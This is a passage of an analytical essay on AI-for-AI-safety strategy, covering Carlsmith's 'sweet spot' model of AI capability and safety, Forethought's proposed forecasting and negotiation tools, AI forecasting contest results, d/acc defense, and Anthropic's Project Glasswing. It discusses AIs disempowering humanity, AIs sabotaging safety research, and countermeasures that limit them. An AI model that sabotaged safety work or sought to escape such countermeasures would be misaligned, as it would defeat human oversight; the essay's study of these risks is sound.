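Whether the order is wrong depends on whether AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous. Carlsmith calls the stage at which it is useful and not yet dangerous the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". He defines it by two conditions:

- The most capable AIs could radically improve the security factors, if people succeed in getting that work out of them.
- These AIs have no way of disempowering humanity that has more than a trivial chance of success, given the countermeasures people have taken.

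The sweet spot therefore depends partly on what people do. Better countermeasures raise its upper limit, and AI labor can help improve them. The lower limit may differ between tasks. For example, AIs might be good enough to help with negotiations well before they are good enough to do alignment research.

Some strategies built around the sweet spot, he writes, have roughly these five steps:

1. Reach the sweet spot, or create it.
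2. Stay there as long as possible.
3. Get the AIs to use their abilities for safety work.
4. Do a very large amount of that work.
5. "Hopefully things are a lot better after that."

Reaching the sweet spot may require large investments in countermeasures, and staying there may require considerable restraint. After that, people have to get good work out of the AIs and pay for enough of it. The fifth step isn't really a step, since it depends on how much the fourth achieved. The list is a fair outline of a strategy, but it includes no criterion for when the work is finished.

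If people build superintelligent agents, Carlsmith thinks they will probably have to leave the sweet spot at some point, because he doubts that limiting such an agent's abilities can keep it safe on its own. They would then enter what he calls the "spicy zone", where AIs could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. Humanity is more vulnerable there if the AIs have many easy ways to take over than if they have one difficult way, and more vulnerable if a single AI could take over than if thousands would have to cooperate.

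People must learn how to control what AIs want before they can enter this zone safely. One commenter pointed out that nearly all of Carlsmith's examples of how AIs already help with alignment, such as monitoring their reasoning or filtering dangerous requests, limit what AIs can do. That help is valuable inside the sweet spot, but it doesn't show that AIs will be good at the research needed to leave it safely.

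### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer's frontier stands at 40 points today and gains 10 points a year. Its safety range ends at 70 and grows by 4 points a year. Suppose too that AIs are safe only because they could not overcome humanity's countermeasures, so the range ends where they could overcome them.

At 60 points, AIs become very useful for research. From then on, the frontier gains 20 points a year, up from 10. If the developer also gives its safety researchers plenty of AI labor, the safety range grows by 12 points a year instead of 4. The sweet spot runs from 60 points to the edge of the safety range.

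After two years, the frontier has reached 60 and the safety range has grown to 78, a gap of 18 points. If all the AI labor goes into capabilities, the gap shrinks by 16 points a year and closes about 13 months later. If safety research gets AI labor as well, the gap shrinks by 8 points a year and takes two and a quarter years to close.

| What the developer does | When the frontier leaves the safety range |
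|---|---|
| Uses AI labor only for capabilities | After 3.1 years |
| Uses AI labor for capabilities and safety | After 4.3 years |
| The same, with a three-year pause starting today | After 8.8 years |
| The same, with a three-year pause at 60 points instead | After 11.8 years |
| The same pause at 60 points, then a limit of 12 points a year on the frontier | Never |

A three-year pause at the sweet spot delays the crossing by 7.5 years, while a three-year pause today delays it by only 4.5. The safety range grows three times as fast during the later pause because AIs do much of the safety work. This is Carlsmith's main reason for holding back at the sweet spot if people can hold back for only a limited time. Waiting until after the sweet spot would mean working with AIs that could already take over.

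A pause widens the gap but doesn't change how fast the frontier and the safety range grow afterward. In the third and fourth rows, the frontier still eventually leaves the safety range. It stays inside permanently only if it never grows faster than the range, either because a rule slows it down, as in the last row, or because safety research speeds up to 20 points a year. With such a rule, the developer could skip the pause and keep its gap of 18 points. But evaluators might easily overestimate the safety range by 20 points, and then the frontier would already be outside it. The pause raises the gap to 54 points, which leaves room for an error of that size.

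In his essay on restraint, Carlsmith reaches a similar view without using numbers. He prefers standards that apply again at each new level of capability, with a realistic way for developers to meet them and move on. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause after which the race resumes as before.

The example also assumes that a sweet spot exists. If AIs became very useful only at 95 points, the frontier would leave the safety range at 90 points, after five years, and no pause within that range would come when AIs were very useful.

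Carlsmith is open to restraint before the sweet spot. Early restraint may make later restraint easier, because people gain practice in coordinating and set up institutions they can use again. He also thinks people are right to distrust anyone who races toward danger while promising to stop at the last moment. The sweet spot is also more dangerous than earlier stages, because the AIs are closer to being able to take over and may be able to greatly speed up capabilities research. In the example, a developer that reaches 60 points and fails to hold back has only a year or two left.

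How long to delay superintelligence depends partly on the other existential risks people would face during the delay. Carlsmith assumes that these risks, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, add up to about 0.1% a year, and supposes for the sake of argument that safe superintelligence would remove them completely. Another year of delay then lowers total existential risk if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. He thinks this is quite easy to achieve for at least a few years, though maybe not for decades. The threshold would be higher if AI made engineered pandemics more likely during the delay, which he considers plausible.

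### Whose safety range?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented on Carlsmith's essay that it had annoyed him because its categories describe the debate about using AI for safety rather than the problem itself. He thought people's objections might well fit those categories, but that what people argue about mostly reflects social dynamics, which are only loosely connected to how future AIs will behave. Wentworth pointed out that Carlsmith asks what the main objections are, when he could have asked how the strategy might fail. He granted that a map of the debate can still help people talk to each other.

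Carlsmith conceded that his series risked being too anchored on the existing debate and that it is usually better to talk about failures than objections. He then asked whether the list left out or misjudged anything of substance. This was the right question, because a list that grew out of a debate can still be correct. In his comments, Wentworth criticized how Carlsmith framed the list but didn't name a failure missing from it.

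Wentworth's criticisms of the model itself are more specific. He accepts a single scale of capability as a simplification, but finds the safety range unclear. It could mean the most capable AI a company could deploy safely if it did everything right, which he thinks no company of more than about ten people ever does in a new field. It could also mean the most capable AI the company could deploy and survive, given how well it actually coordinates internally. These two levels of capability may be very different.

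He also asks whose safety range the model describes, since every developer has its own frontier and its own range, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. The worked example can be extended with a rival that has the same frontier but weaker containment, so its safety range starts at 60 points instead of 70. If the rival uses AI labor only for capabilities, its frontier leaves its range after two and a half years, six months into the first developer's pause. The catastrophe may then happen even though the first developer has done everything the five steps require.

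Wentworth sees a similar difficulty with risk evaluation. He asks who does the evaluating, how the results reach the people in charge, and why those people would act on them. He also doubts that it makes sense to treat the frontier and the safety range separately, since most of what people do probably affects both. For instance, a method that makes AIs follow instructions more reliably may widen the safety range, but it also makes them better assistants for capabilities research.

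Carlsmith replied that his earlier essay discusses many of these complications. In it, he says that one careful developer isn't enough, that rivals may push each other into taking greater risks, and that shared research, standards and enforcement affect them all. He had tried more complicated versions of the model and decided against them. He thought specifying who evaluates the risks would add too much detail. He accepted that the frontier and the range are not independent, but still found it natural to think of danger growing with capability and of safety having to keep up. He said that choosing between such schemes is partly a matter of taste, and invited specific suggestions for a better one.

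This is a fair defense of the model as a way of sorting proposals, but a less convincing defense of the five steps, because all the leading developers have to stay in the sweet spot together. Carlsmith knows this, and his later essay on restraint is largely about how hard it would be. But the drawing shows only one frontier and one safety range, which makes the second step look like a single company's decision rather than the problem of international politics that Yudkowsky and Critch disagreed about.

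### A thousand cuts and no fixed endpoint

Carlsmith objects that thinking in terms of pivotal acts tends to assume the world is doomed by default, which he doesn't take for granted. He also thinks it can mislead people about the improvements they need, which may come from a very large number of undramatic actions by many people, institutions and AIs. He says we might call this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", and credits the point to Christiano, though he also mentions Critch.

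In his model, a small improvement might be a better test for dangerous abilities, an inspection agreement between two countries, or a repair to some widely used software. Each would widen the safety range or slow the frontier a little. This resembles playing forty small cards in Arbital's game, each raising the chance of a good outcome by one point, except that these gains can build on each other. A small gain in safety can let people use a more capable AI, which then helps with the next gain. If the safety loop works as he hopes, many small improvements could have a far larger effect together than they would separately.

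The goal of all these improvements is to solve the alignment problem. Carlsmith counts it as solved once someone has built superintelligent agents and can safely get their main benefits, provided that no loss of control has happened yet. He deliberately leaves out "permanent safety", in which humanity is forever secure against losing control. Aiming for something so final seems to him like trying to "grip too hard" and control the future too much.

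He even leaves out safety for the first few decades after superintelligence. By his definition, one developer could solve the problem while a rogue AI from another laboratory was loose and about to take over. He does this partly to concentrate on the technical problem. He also finds some ways of stabilizing the world frightening, especially those that involve heavy top-down control.

He relies on safe superintelligence to help with the remaining problems, including aligning the next generation of AIs, dealing with reckless developers and improving cooperation between governments. In his essay on restraint, Carlsmith says that superintelligence can ultimately help civilization reach significant levels of existential security, but that he wouldn't be surprised if the years just after its arrival were still dangerous. It is reasonable for one person's plan to stop at safe superintelligence,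 but a developer that gets that far would still have to end the acute risk period, though it would have a powerful means of doing so.

The same gap affects what Carlsmith calls "waystations", the intermediate goals of a strategy. His examples include a global pause, AIs that do alignment research, and software copies of human brains. With a good waystation, it is clear why the remaining work is much easier, but people who reach it still need a plan for that work. In a comment on that essay, Chris Leong proposed adding an "endgame", a state in which existential risk from AI is negligible forever, or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. This is close to existential security, but it covers only risk from AI. In Carlsmith's model, an endgame would mean that every developer's frontier stays inside its safety range for at least that long, which is a much stronger condition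 than one developer reaching superintelligence safely.

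## AI tools for foresight and coordination

Unlike Carlsmith, who starts from what a civilization needs, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt start from the tools. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, written at Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, they ask which AI applications people should try to develop early. They think people have some control over when particular applications arrive, even if nobody controls the pace of AI as a whole.

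### Three kinds of tool

"AI Tools for Existential Security" groups the most promising applications by whether they help people anticipate challenges, agree on a response, or carry it out.

Epistemic tools help people understand what lies ahead. They include forecasting, fact-checking and help with philosophical questions, since humanity could also ruin its future through a subtle moral error. Suppose two governments disagree about how soon AI will let a small group design a dangerous virus, and each suspects the other's estimate is self-serving. An AI forecaster with a long public record of accurate predictions could give them an estimate they could both plan around. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that trusted systems will align expectations in this way. Such a system could be useful even if it were no more accurate than the best human experts, because neither government would see it as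 the other's expert.

Coordination tools are meant to help groups whose separate incentives keep them from an outcome they would all prefer. The main example is developing AI slowly enough to be justifiably confident that it is safe. One laboratory might be willing to delay a release by up to three months if its rival did the same, while the rival would accept up to two. If both feared that offering to slow down would look weak, neither would make an offer. An automated negotiator that received both limits in confidence could propose a two-month delay. If no deal were possible, neither side would learn the other's limit. Other coordination tools are for verifying treaties and for monitoring dangerous activities without exposing private information.

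Risk-targeted tools each address one danger directly. In a pandemic, for instance, an app could use detailed information about each user's contacts to give personal advice about exposure, which would take far too much human labor today. Other examples are automated alignment research, better information security and screening for dangerous pathogens.

The list leaves out applications that might reduce existential risk indirectly. For example, better crops could make war less likely, which could in turn reduce existential risk. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt guess that such tools deserve lower priority, and Arbital's warning about the funder and the self-driving trucks supports that guess.

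The paper does not define its aim, existential security. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) do not define it either and only contrast it with defending society broadly. All three kinds of tool could therefore work well without ending the acute risk period.

### Why a few months could matter

Companies tend to build a valuable application soon after AI becomes good enough for it, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find it hard to imagine speeding up an important one by decades. But money and talent take time to reach every opportunity, so extra effort could still help. It might bring forward the most obviously profitable applications by only weeks or a few months, and those that are harder to imagine or sell by many months or even years.

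They argue that a small speed-up can be enough when AI is improving quickly. AI capabilities may change greatly within a few months, so developing a protective capability that much sooner could make it arrive before the dangerous one it is meant to counter. They add in a footnote that the order of arrival is not the only thing that matters, because people also need time to build other systems on top of the protective capability.

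How much a speed-up helps depends on how close together the two capabilities arrive. Suppose the protective tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from a year early to a year late. It then has a 50% chance of being late, and the average time without protection, counting early arrivals as zero, is three months. Speeding the tool up by three months lowers the chance to 37.5% and the average to about 1.7 months. If the gap could instead be up to five years either way, the same speed-up lowers the chance of being late only from 50% to 47.5%. The timing argument therefore works best for pairs of capabilities that depend on the same advances in AI and so arrive at nearly the same time.

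The speed-up also has to last until it is needed, and Forethought lists several ways it could disappear. If donors pay for a tool, companies that would have built it may turn to something else. Later AIs may make the same work trivially easy, or a new kind of AI may make it useless, as deep learning did to older translation software. Forethought replies that markets may take a year or two to adjust, and that people can choose work that is commercially unattractive or hard to automate, such as biological experiments that take a fixed amount of time. This advice is sensible, but it narrows the program. Outside effort gains the most time on applications that few customers want, and these may also be the hardest to get people to use.

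### Four ways to speed up a tool

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe four levers:

- *Data and evaluation.* Developers need examples of good work to train on and ways to grade the results. For a tool that helps people avoid bad decisions, someone could collect records of past mistakes. For automated research, scientists could save the working notes and conversations they normally throw away. A good test also gives developers a target to compete on.
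- *Scaffolding.* This is the software around a model that lets it search for information, use other programs and work through a task in stages. The next generation of models may make it obsolete, but it could still be worth building if it helps during a critical period.
- *Compute allocation.* As AIs take over research and development, progress on an application will depend more and more on how much computing power it gets. Company leaders and governments could commit some of that power to protective applications in advance.
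- *Adoption.* A tool can fail because it is awkward to use, because nobody trusts it, or because the institution that needs it is not ready. Designers can improve the interface or the privacy protections while the underlying AI is still improving.

They leave out learning algorithms, and in most cases model architecture, because advances there are usually too general to help one application more than others. Evaluation has a milder form of the same problem, since training a model to do well on a negotiation test may also make it better at other things. They recommend tests that minimize this spillover.

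Some people worry that work on any AI application brings dangerous AI closer. In the appendices, Forethought answers that a negotiation tool is peripheral to core AI progress. It might attract investment to AI, but it might also draw talented people away from more dangerous work, and the net effect is probably very small. Automating research in one field is harder to defend, because the methods may carry over to AI research. In that case, Forethought says, people have to weigh the benefit of having the application sooner against the benefit of more time to prepare. That is the right comparison, but the answer depends on how valuable each reader thinks more time would be.

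### Building without permission

Part of the program's appeal is that a group can pursue it without anyone else's permission. Delaying a dangerous application usually takes broad agreement, because if one group discourages investors from backing it, other investors may step in. Anyone can make a breakthrough on a useful tool, and most people will welcome it. Forethought also regards speeding up good applications as more cooperative than slowing technology down, which means working against people who often have honest reasons for wanting the technology.

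Building AI tools for coordination requires less consensus than using them. A single startup can build a negotiation system, but two rival laboratories have to agree to negotiate through it. A good tool may, however, make consensus easier to reach.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt nevertheless think that perhaps 30% of people in the field of existential risk should already focus on this work, and that the share could easily rise above half by the time the applications are "a big deal". They argue that it lets people direct far more cognitive labor than they could supply themselves, that too few people have explored it, and that many can work on it at once without competing for the attention of the same few politicians. They offer no calculation for either percentage, and their reasons support moving many more people into the work better than they support any particular share. They advise individuals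 to find parts of their own work that are self-contained and worth repeating thousands of times, to document good examples, and not to spend years on something an AI will soon do cheaply.

### Two of the designs

Nearly a year later, Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) began to describe what such tools might look like. Its tools for collective epistemics would add helpful context to misleading posts, highlight sentences that are persuasive but misleading, show how reliable a speaker has been on a topic, and trace a claim to its source. Other groups of tools cover personal decisions, strategic awareness and coordination.

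"Ambient superforecasting" would make a forecast as easy to get as a search result. A superforecaster is someone whose predictions have proved exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness give the example of someone asking how good AI in the United Kingdom will be in two years. The system turns this into questions with checkable answers, perhaps about British models' scores on a standard test. For each question, a model trained for forecasting looks up how often similar things have happened, searches for recent information and estimates a probability. The system then uses the results to answer the original question, explains how the checkable questions might differ from what the person meant, and warns them if its record on such topics is weak.

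A companion tool would explore what might happen if someone took a particular action. It would run hundreds of simulations in which AIs play the main actors and another AI, the game master, judges the effects of their choices. Forethought acknowledges that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then, and that any bias in the game master would affect every run. Hundreds of runs may therefore look like strong evidence even though they all repeat the same mistake.

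For coordination, Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* include an automated negotiation system that would work roughly like this:

1. Each party tells an AI delegate what it wants. The delegate reads the relevant documents and asks about anything important that it cannot work out.
2. The delegate considers how the negotiation might go and chooses a strategy for its own side.
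3. A neutral mediator, which a trusted third party runs, talks to all the delegates. It can hear secrets from one side without passing them to the other.
4. The mediator searches for deals that every side would think well of and proposes them.
5. Each delegate takes the proposal back to its own party and explains what it would cost to ask for more.

Faster communication will not remove every obstacle, because a party can sometimes do better by lying to the mediator. Forethought mentions impossibility theorems on this point, the best known of which Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. In a simple case, a seller and a buyer each privately know what an object is worth to them, and any value from 0 to 100 is equally likely for each. The buyer values it more in half of all cases, so a sale could benefit both. But if both are free to walk away and nobody subsidizes the sale, no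 procedure can bring about all of these sales when each side acts in its own interest. The best procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's, so it misses about 44% of the beneficial sales and 16% of the total benefit.

An AI mediator that can't verify what the parties tell it faces the same limit. It could do better if the parties let it check their claims, for example by reading a company's internal records, answering one agreed question about them and then deleting its copy. Forethought describes a confidential auditor of this kind, which seems to me more valuable than a faster negotiator.

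Neither system is ready for high-stakes use. Forethought says the necessary security does not exist yet, and nobody knows how to make a delegate serve a person's deeper interests instead of pleasing them in the moment. It suggests starting with low-stakes disputes, such as the temperature of an office. If the delegates and the mediator all ran on the same underlying model, they would share its blind spots, and the parties might not notice.

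### Who gains from easier coordination

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warned in 2025 that some coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power over everyone else. They were particularly worried about tools for making binding commitments, because people might race to extort one another with credible threats, or humanity might lock in choices before it was wise enough to make them. Forethought repeats the warning in more detail, naming price-fixing, crime rings, collusion between AI companies and coup plots.

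Easier coordination could help plotters, even if large groups have more to gain from it because small groups already find it easier to recognize their shared interests and act on them. Many plotters hold back because approaching the wrong person is dangerous. A confidential matchmaking service that introduced only people who had privately expressed the same wish would remove much of that danger. Forethought recognizes a dilemma in its own design for such a service. If the data are widely available, companies and states can use them for surveillance, but if the data are completely private, criminals can use the service to collude.

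Forethought gives three reasons for building these tools despite the risk that they help plotters. First, the benefits could be very large, and may be close to necessary for getting through the arrival of advanced AI safely. Second, someone else will probably build the tools otherwise, with less thought about the risks. Third, some versions, such as open facilitation of group discussions, offer little to a plotter. The third reason is the most convincing, but it does not cover the tools that matter most here, because rival laboratories and states need confidentiality for the same reason that plotters do. Forethought accepts that whether the benefits outweigh the risks is an open question and asks for more analysis.

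Foresight tools have a milder version of this problem. Forethought notes that if better forecasts keep getting more expensive, the richest actors could use them to outmaneuver everyone else. It therefore favors distributing the tools widely.

### AI forecasters against people

Forecasting has the best evidence of any part of the program. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests between AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters, whom it selects for their track records. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935).

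For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

| Round | Bot team's score | Approximate shortfall in probability | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
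| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 18% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% | No |

The best people still did slightly better individually than the best bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer round, although professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine a season earlier. Adding more bots to the team did not help either, as all 274 together scored −12.08.

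Results from ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, support the same conclusion. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Half of the questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices, and AIs had matched the superforecasters on these by May. The other half come from prediction platforms and more often concern unusual events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on this half.

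Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects, however, that the institute compares improving AIs with forecasts that people made only once, in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

A further difficulty is that forecasters on the platform questions could see a recent market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with that price and found that, after correcting for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 they would have got by always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1,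 but copying it would have scored 70.93.

Those basic models lack the search tools and scaffolding of the leading systems, so their results are weak evidence about the best AI forecasters. But they do show that a good score on a question with a market price can depend heavily on that price. The Metaculus contest is better evidence of independent skill, because people and bots forecast in the same season and Metaculus hides the professionals' answers from the bots.

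AIs have also done well in open forecasting competitions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that AIs held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup, with a bot in the lead. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concluded that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions.

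Alexander also estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized systems. If so, specialized training and scaffolding brought expert-level forecasting forward by about half a year, the kind of gain that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hoped for. But forecasting startups built many of these systems, which suggests that philanthropists may do more good with tools that attract less commercial interest.

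### From accuracy to decisions

Questions in forecasting contests usually have clear answers within months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats as unresolved whether AI forecasters' accuracy extends to the vaguer, longer-term questions that plans for existential security depend on. Forethought adds that past frequencies are least useful for some of the most important questions.

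Decision makers also need conditional forecasts, which Alexander lists among the remaining challenges. A government considering a pause in AI development wants to know how likely a catastrophe is with the pause and without it. Only one of these futures will happen, so nobody can score the other forecast. Even accurate forecasts could mislead, because governments are more likely to pause when they have seen alarming evidence. Catastrophe might therefore be more common after pauses even if every pause made it less likely. An AI forecaster has to separate the effect of the pause from the reasons for it, and a good record on ordinary questions does not prove that it can.

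For group deliberation, Forethought points to the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that researchers at Google DeepMind and their colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. Participants wrote their opinions on a political question, and the AI drafted statements that the group might agree on, then revised a draft in response to their criticism. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people chose the AI's statements over those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and group members' views often moved closer together. This advantage was modest, and nobody had to give anything up, whereas two laboratories bargaining over a delay would have billions of dollars at stake and reasons to mislead the mediator.

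None of these results shows that a better forecast or an AI's proposal changed an important decision, because the contests measure accuracy and the deliberation experiments measure preferences and opinions. AI forecasts have begun to reach the public. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents probabilities and reasoning from three AI forecasting companies alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community. Published forecasts could influence decisions, but only if people with authority act on them.

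Forethought expects adoption of these tools to depend on people inside governments and companies who are willing to stake their reputations on something new. It also expects diplomacy to adopt coordination tools more slowly than business does, though the stakes there may be very high. An AI forecaster could earn the necessary trust through years of public predictions, but if AI advances as fast as Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt fear, the most important decisions may come before then.

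## Building defenses ahead of attacks

Some writers regard defensive technology as the best route to lasting safety because a secure computer or a well-ventilated building protects whoever uses it, while an AI forecaster or negotiator protects people only if those with power act on its advice. With good enough defenses, no laboratory or government would need the power to shut down all the others. People could start building much of this protection today without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is, and it would keep working even after politicians lost interest. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes the underlying problem as how to benefit from technology while supplying enough safety.

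### From differential development to d/acc

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose work made existential risk a field of study, proposed "differential technological development" in 2002. He doubted that anyone could prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He argued that they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against natural hazards or other technologies. A world that gets a broad antiviral drug five years before cheap virus engineering is much safer than one that gets it five years after, even though both end up with the same two technologies.

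Vitalik Buterin gave this idea a political side in November 2023. The "d" in d/acc stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. He took the suffix from e/acc, a movement that wants to speed up technology in general. Buterin agrees that delaying technology by even a decade has enormous costs, but he wants people to choose what they speed up. He favors technologies in four areas:

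- *Large-scale physical defense* includes local supplies of power, food and communications. Buterin expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains.
- *Biological defense* includes clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, rapid tests, and vaccines that ordinary medical facilities can make.
- *Cyber defense* covers attacks where people easily agree on who the attacker is, such as the theft of money from an online wallet. Examples are secure chips and programs that isolate untrusted software.
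- *Information defense* covers disputes where they don't agree, such as those over misinformation. Buterin likes Community Notes, a system on X that adds a note to a post when people with different political views find the note helpful.

Buterin wants to do this without a central authority, partly because people don't seem to trust any candidate for that role. In nine small online polls, he asked whether people would rather let a single group monopolize advanced AI or delay it by ten years for everyone. The majority chose the delay every time, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body. His respondents weren't a representative sample of the public, but the results suggest that putting one institution in charge would meet resistance.

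In his sequel, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin adds that central authorities can be the source of danger. For example, research funded by several governments may have started the Covid pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease spreads through the air. He also thinks decentralization depends on defense. Mountains helped Switzerland stay free. Where attack is easy, he expects conflict until the strongest party rules everyone.

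That last argument is the best of these, but defenses protect whoever has them. Strong encryption that hides a dissident from a dictator can also hide a reckless AI project from inspectors. Widespread good defenses could therefore make dangerous projects harder to stop, and the world would have to rely more on surviving them.

Carlsmith welcomes many of the same technologies, but only as help with the alignment problem. Buterin would want them even if alignment turned out to be easy, because people could still use obedient AIs to make plagues or run a dictatorship. He also wants defenses that don't depend on "the good guys (or good AIs)" being in charge. Carlsmith's safety loop, by contrast, fails if the AIs doing the research sabotage it.

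Buterin is optimistic partly because people have repaired damage done by earlier technology, as with smog and the ozone layer. They had years to notice those problems and respond. There is no second attempt after an existential catastrophe, so the defense has to be ready before the first serious attack.

### What lets defense win

Defenders have to close every way in, because an attacker needs only one. They can make up for this disadvantage when a defense is cheap to copy. Once a programmer has repaired a software flaw, sending the repair to a billion phones costs almost nothing, and an attacker who spent months on that flaw has to start again. Defenses that need a new factory or a trained guard for every site are much harder to spread.

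Defenders also have to notice attacks. Copying a file may leave no sign, unlike emptying a bank account. Buterin worries about engineered diseases partly because nobody may be able to tell who released one. Threats of punishment do very little to deter attackers who can't be identified.

Even an easy repair to a visible flaw is useless if it comes too late. When attackers and defenders have the same AI, timing matters most.

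Suppose a popular program contains a serious flaw, and an attacker and a defender start looking for it on the same day with the same AI. Each needs *m* weeks on average, with the same chance of success in every week of searching. The attacker can use the flaw at once. After the defender finds it, users remain exposed for another *L* weeks while people write, test and install the patch. The chance that the attacker can use the flaw before the patch is in place is then

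1 − ½e^(−L/m).

If patching is instant, the attacker has a 50% chance of finding the flaw before it is patched, since each side is equally likely to find it first. Any delay in patching favors the attacker. This advantage grows as AI improves, because better AI shortens the search while the delay stays the same.

Now let the defender start *H* weeks early, with *H* longer than *L*. The attacker's chance falls to

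½e^(−(H−L)/m).

The table shows this chance for patching delays of two weeks and 13 weeks. The longer delay roughly matches an October 2026 Moody's finding that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

| Average search time | 2-week delay, no head start | 13-week delay, no head start | 13-week delay, 26-week head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 weeks | 52% | 61% | 39% |
| 10 weeks | 59% | 86% | 14% |
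| 1 week | 93% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

Better AI helps whichever side the timing already favors. If defenders' head start is longer than the patching delay, faster searching lets them find and repair almost all vulnerabilities in time, but if it is shorter, attackers can exploit almost all of them first. With a patching delay of 39 weeks, a defender who starts 26 weeks early is no better off than one who has a 13-week delay and no head start.

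The percentages in the table are for a single flaw, and an attacker may need only one. If a program has 20 flaws and the attacker has an independent 14% chance of succeeding with each, the chance of succeeding with at least one is about 95%. Defenders therefore need to be close to the bottom right corner of the table.

In the long run, defenders have a great advantage because developers can use AI to find and fix flaws in new code before they release it. Users then have nothing to patch, and an attacker with the same AI would find little. Most of the danger is in old code that is already in use and in devices that nobody updates.

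### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave defenders a head start of this kind. It judged its AI model Claude Mythos Preview to be better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it withheld the model from the public because its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would instead give access to companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and promised them up to $100 million in free use. In June, it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many in fields such as power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

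Mythos found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's later totals, including at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July and another 5,500 from scans of open-source software by October. Assessors had rated more than 33,000 of these flaws high or critical in severity, and Anthropic thought the real number was at least five times higher.

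Organizations that repair their own code have fixed many flaws with AI. Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Companies also used a weaker, publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Work on open-source software has gone much more slowly because its maintainers are often volunteers. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, preserved some of Anthropic's figures from May, and Anthropic's dashboard (2026) has the November figures.

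| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week between those dates. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open in November, even if Anthropic sent no more. Some of those reports are mistaken and some patches probably went uncounted, so the true backlog is smaller, but it is still far too large to clear with a head start of a few months.

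Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, but that average necessarily excludes flaws that haven't been patched. By May, maintainers had dealt with 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Most of the delay seems to come from checking reports and waiting for someone to have time for them. Mythos can also write patches, but people still have to review them, and The Hacker News notes that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws.

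The number of reports also overstates how much useful work AI has done. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, argued in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that duplicates and withdrawn findings cast doubt on Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings reviewed by outside firms were real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) partly explains this, because it defines the rate so that duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix count as real. A correct finding can therefore still waste a volunteer maintainer's time.

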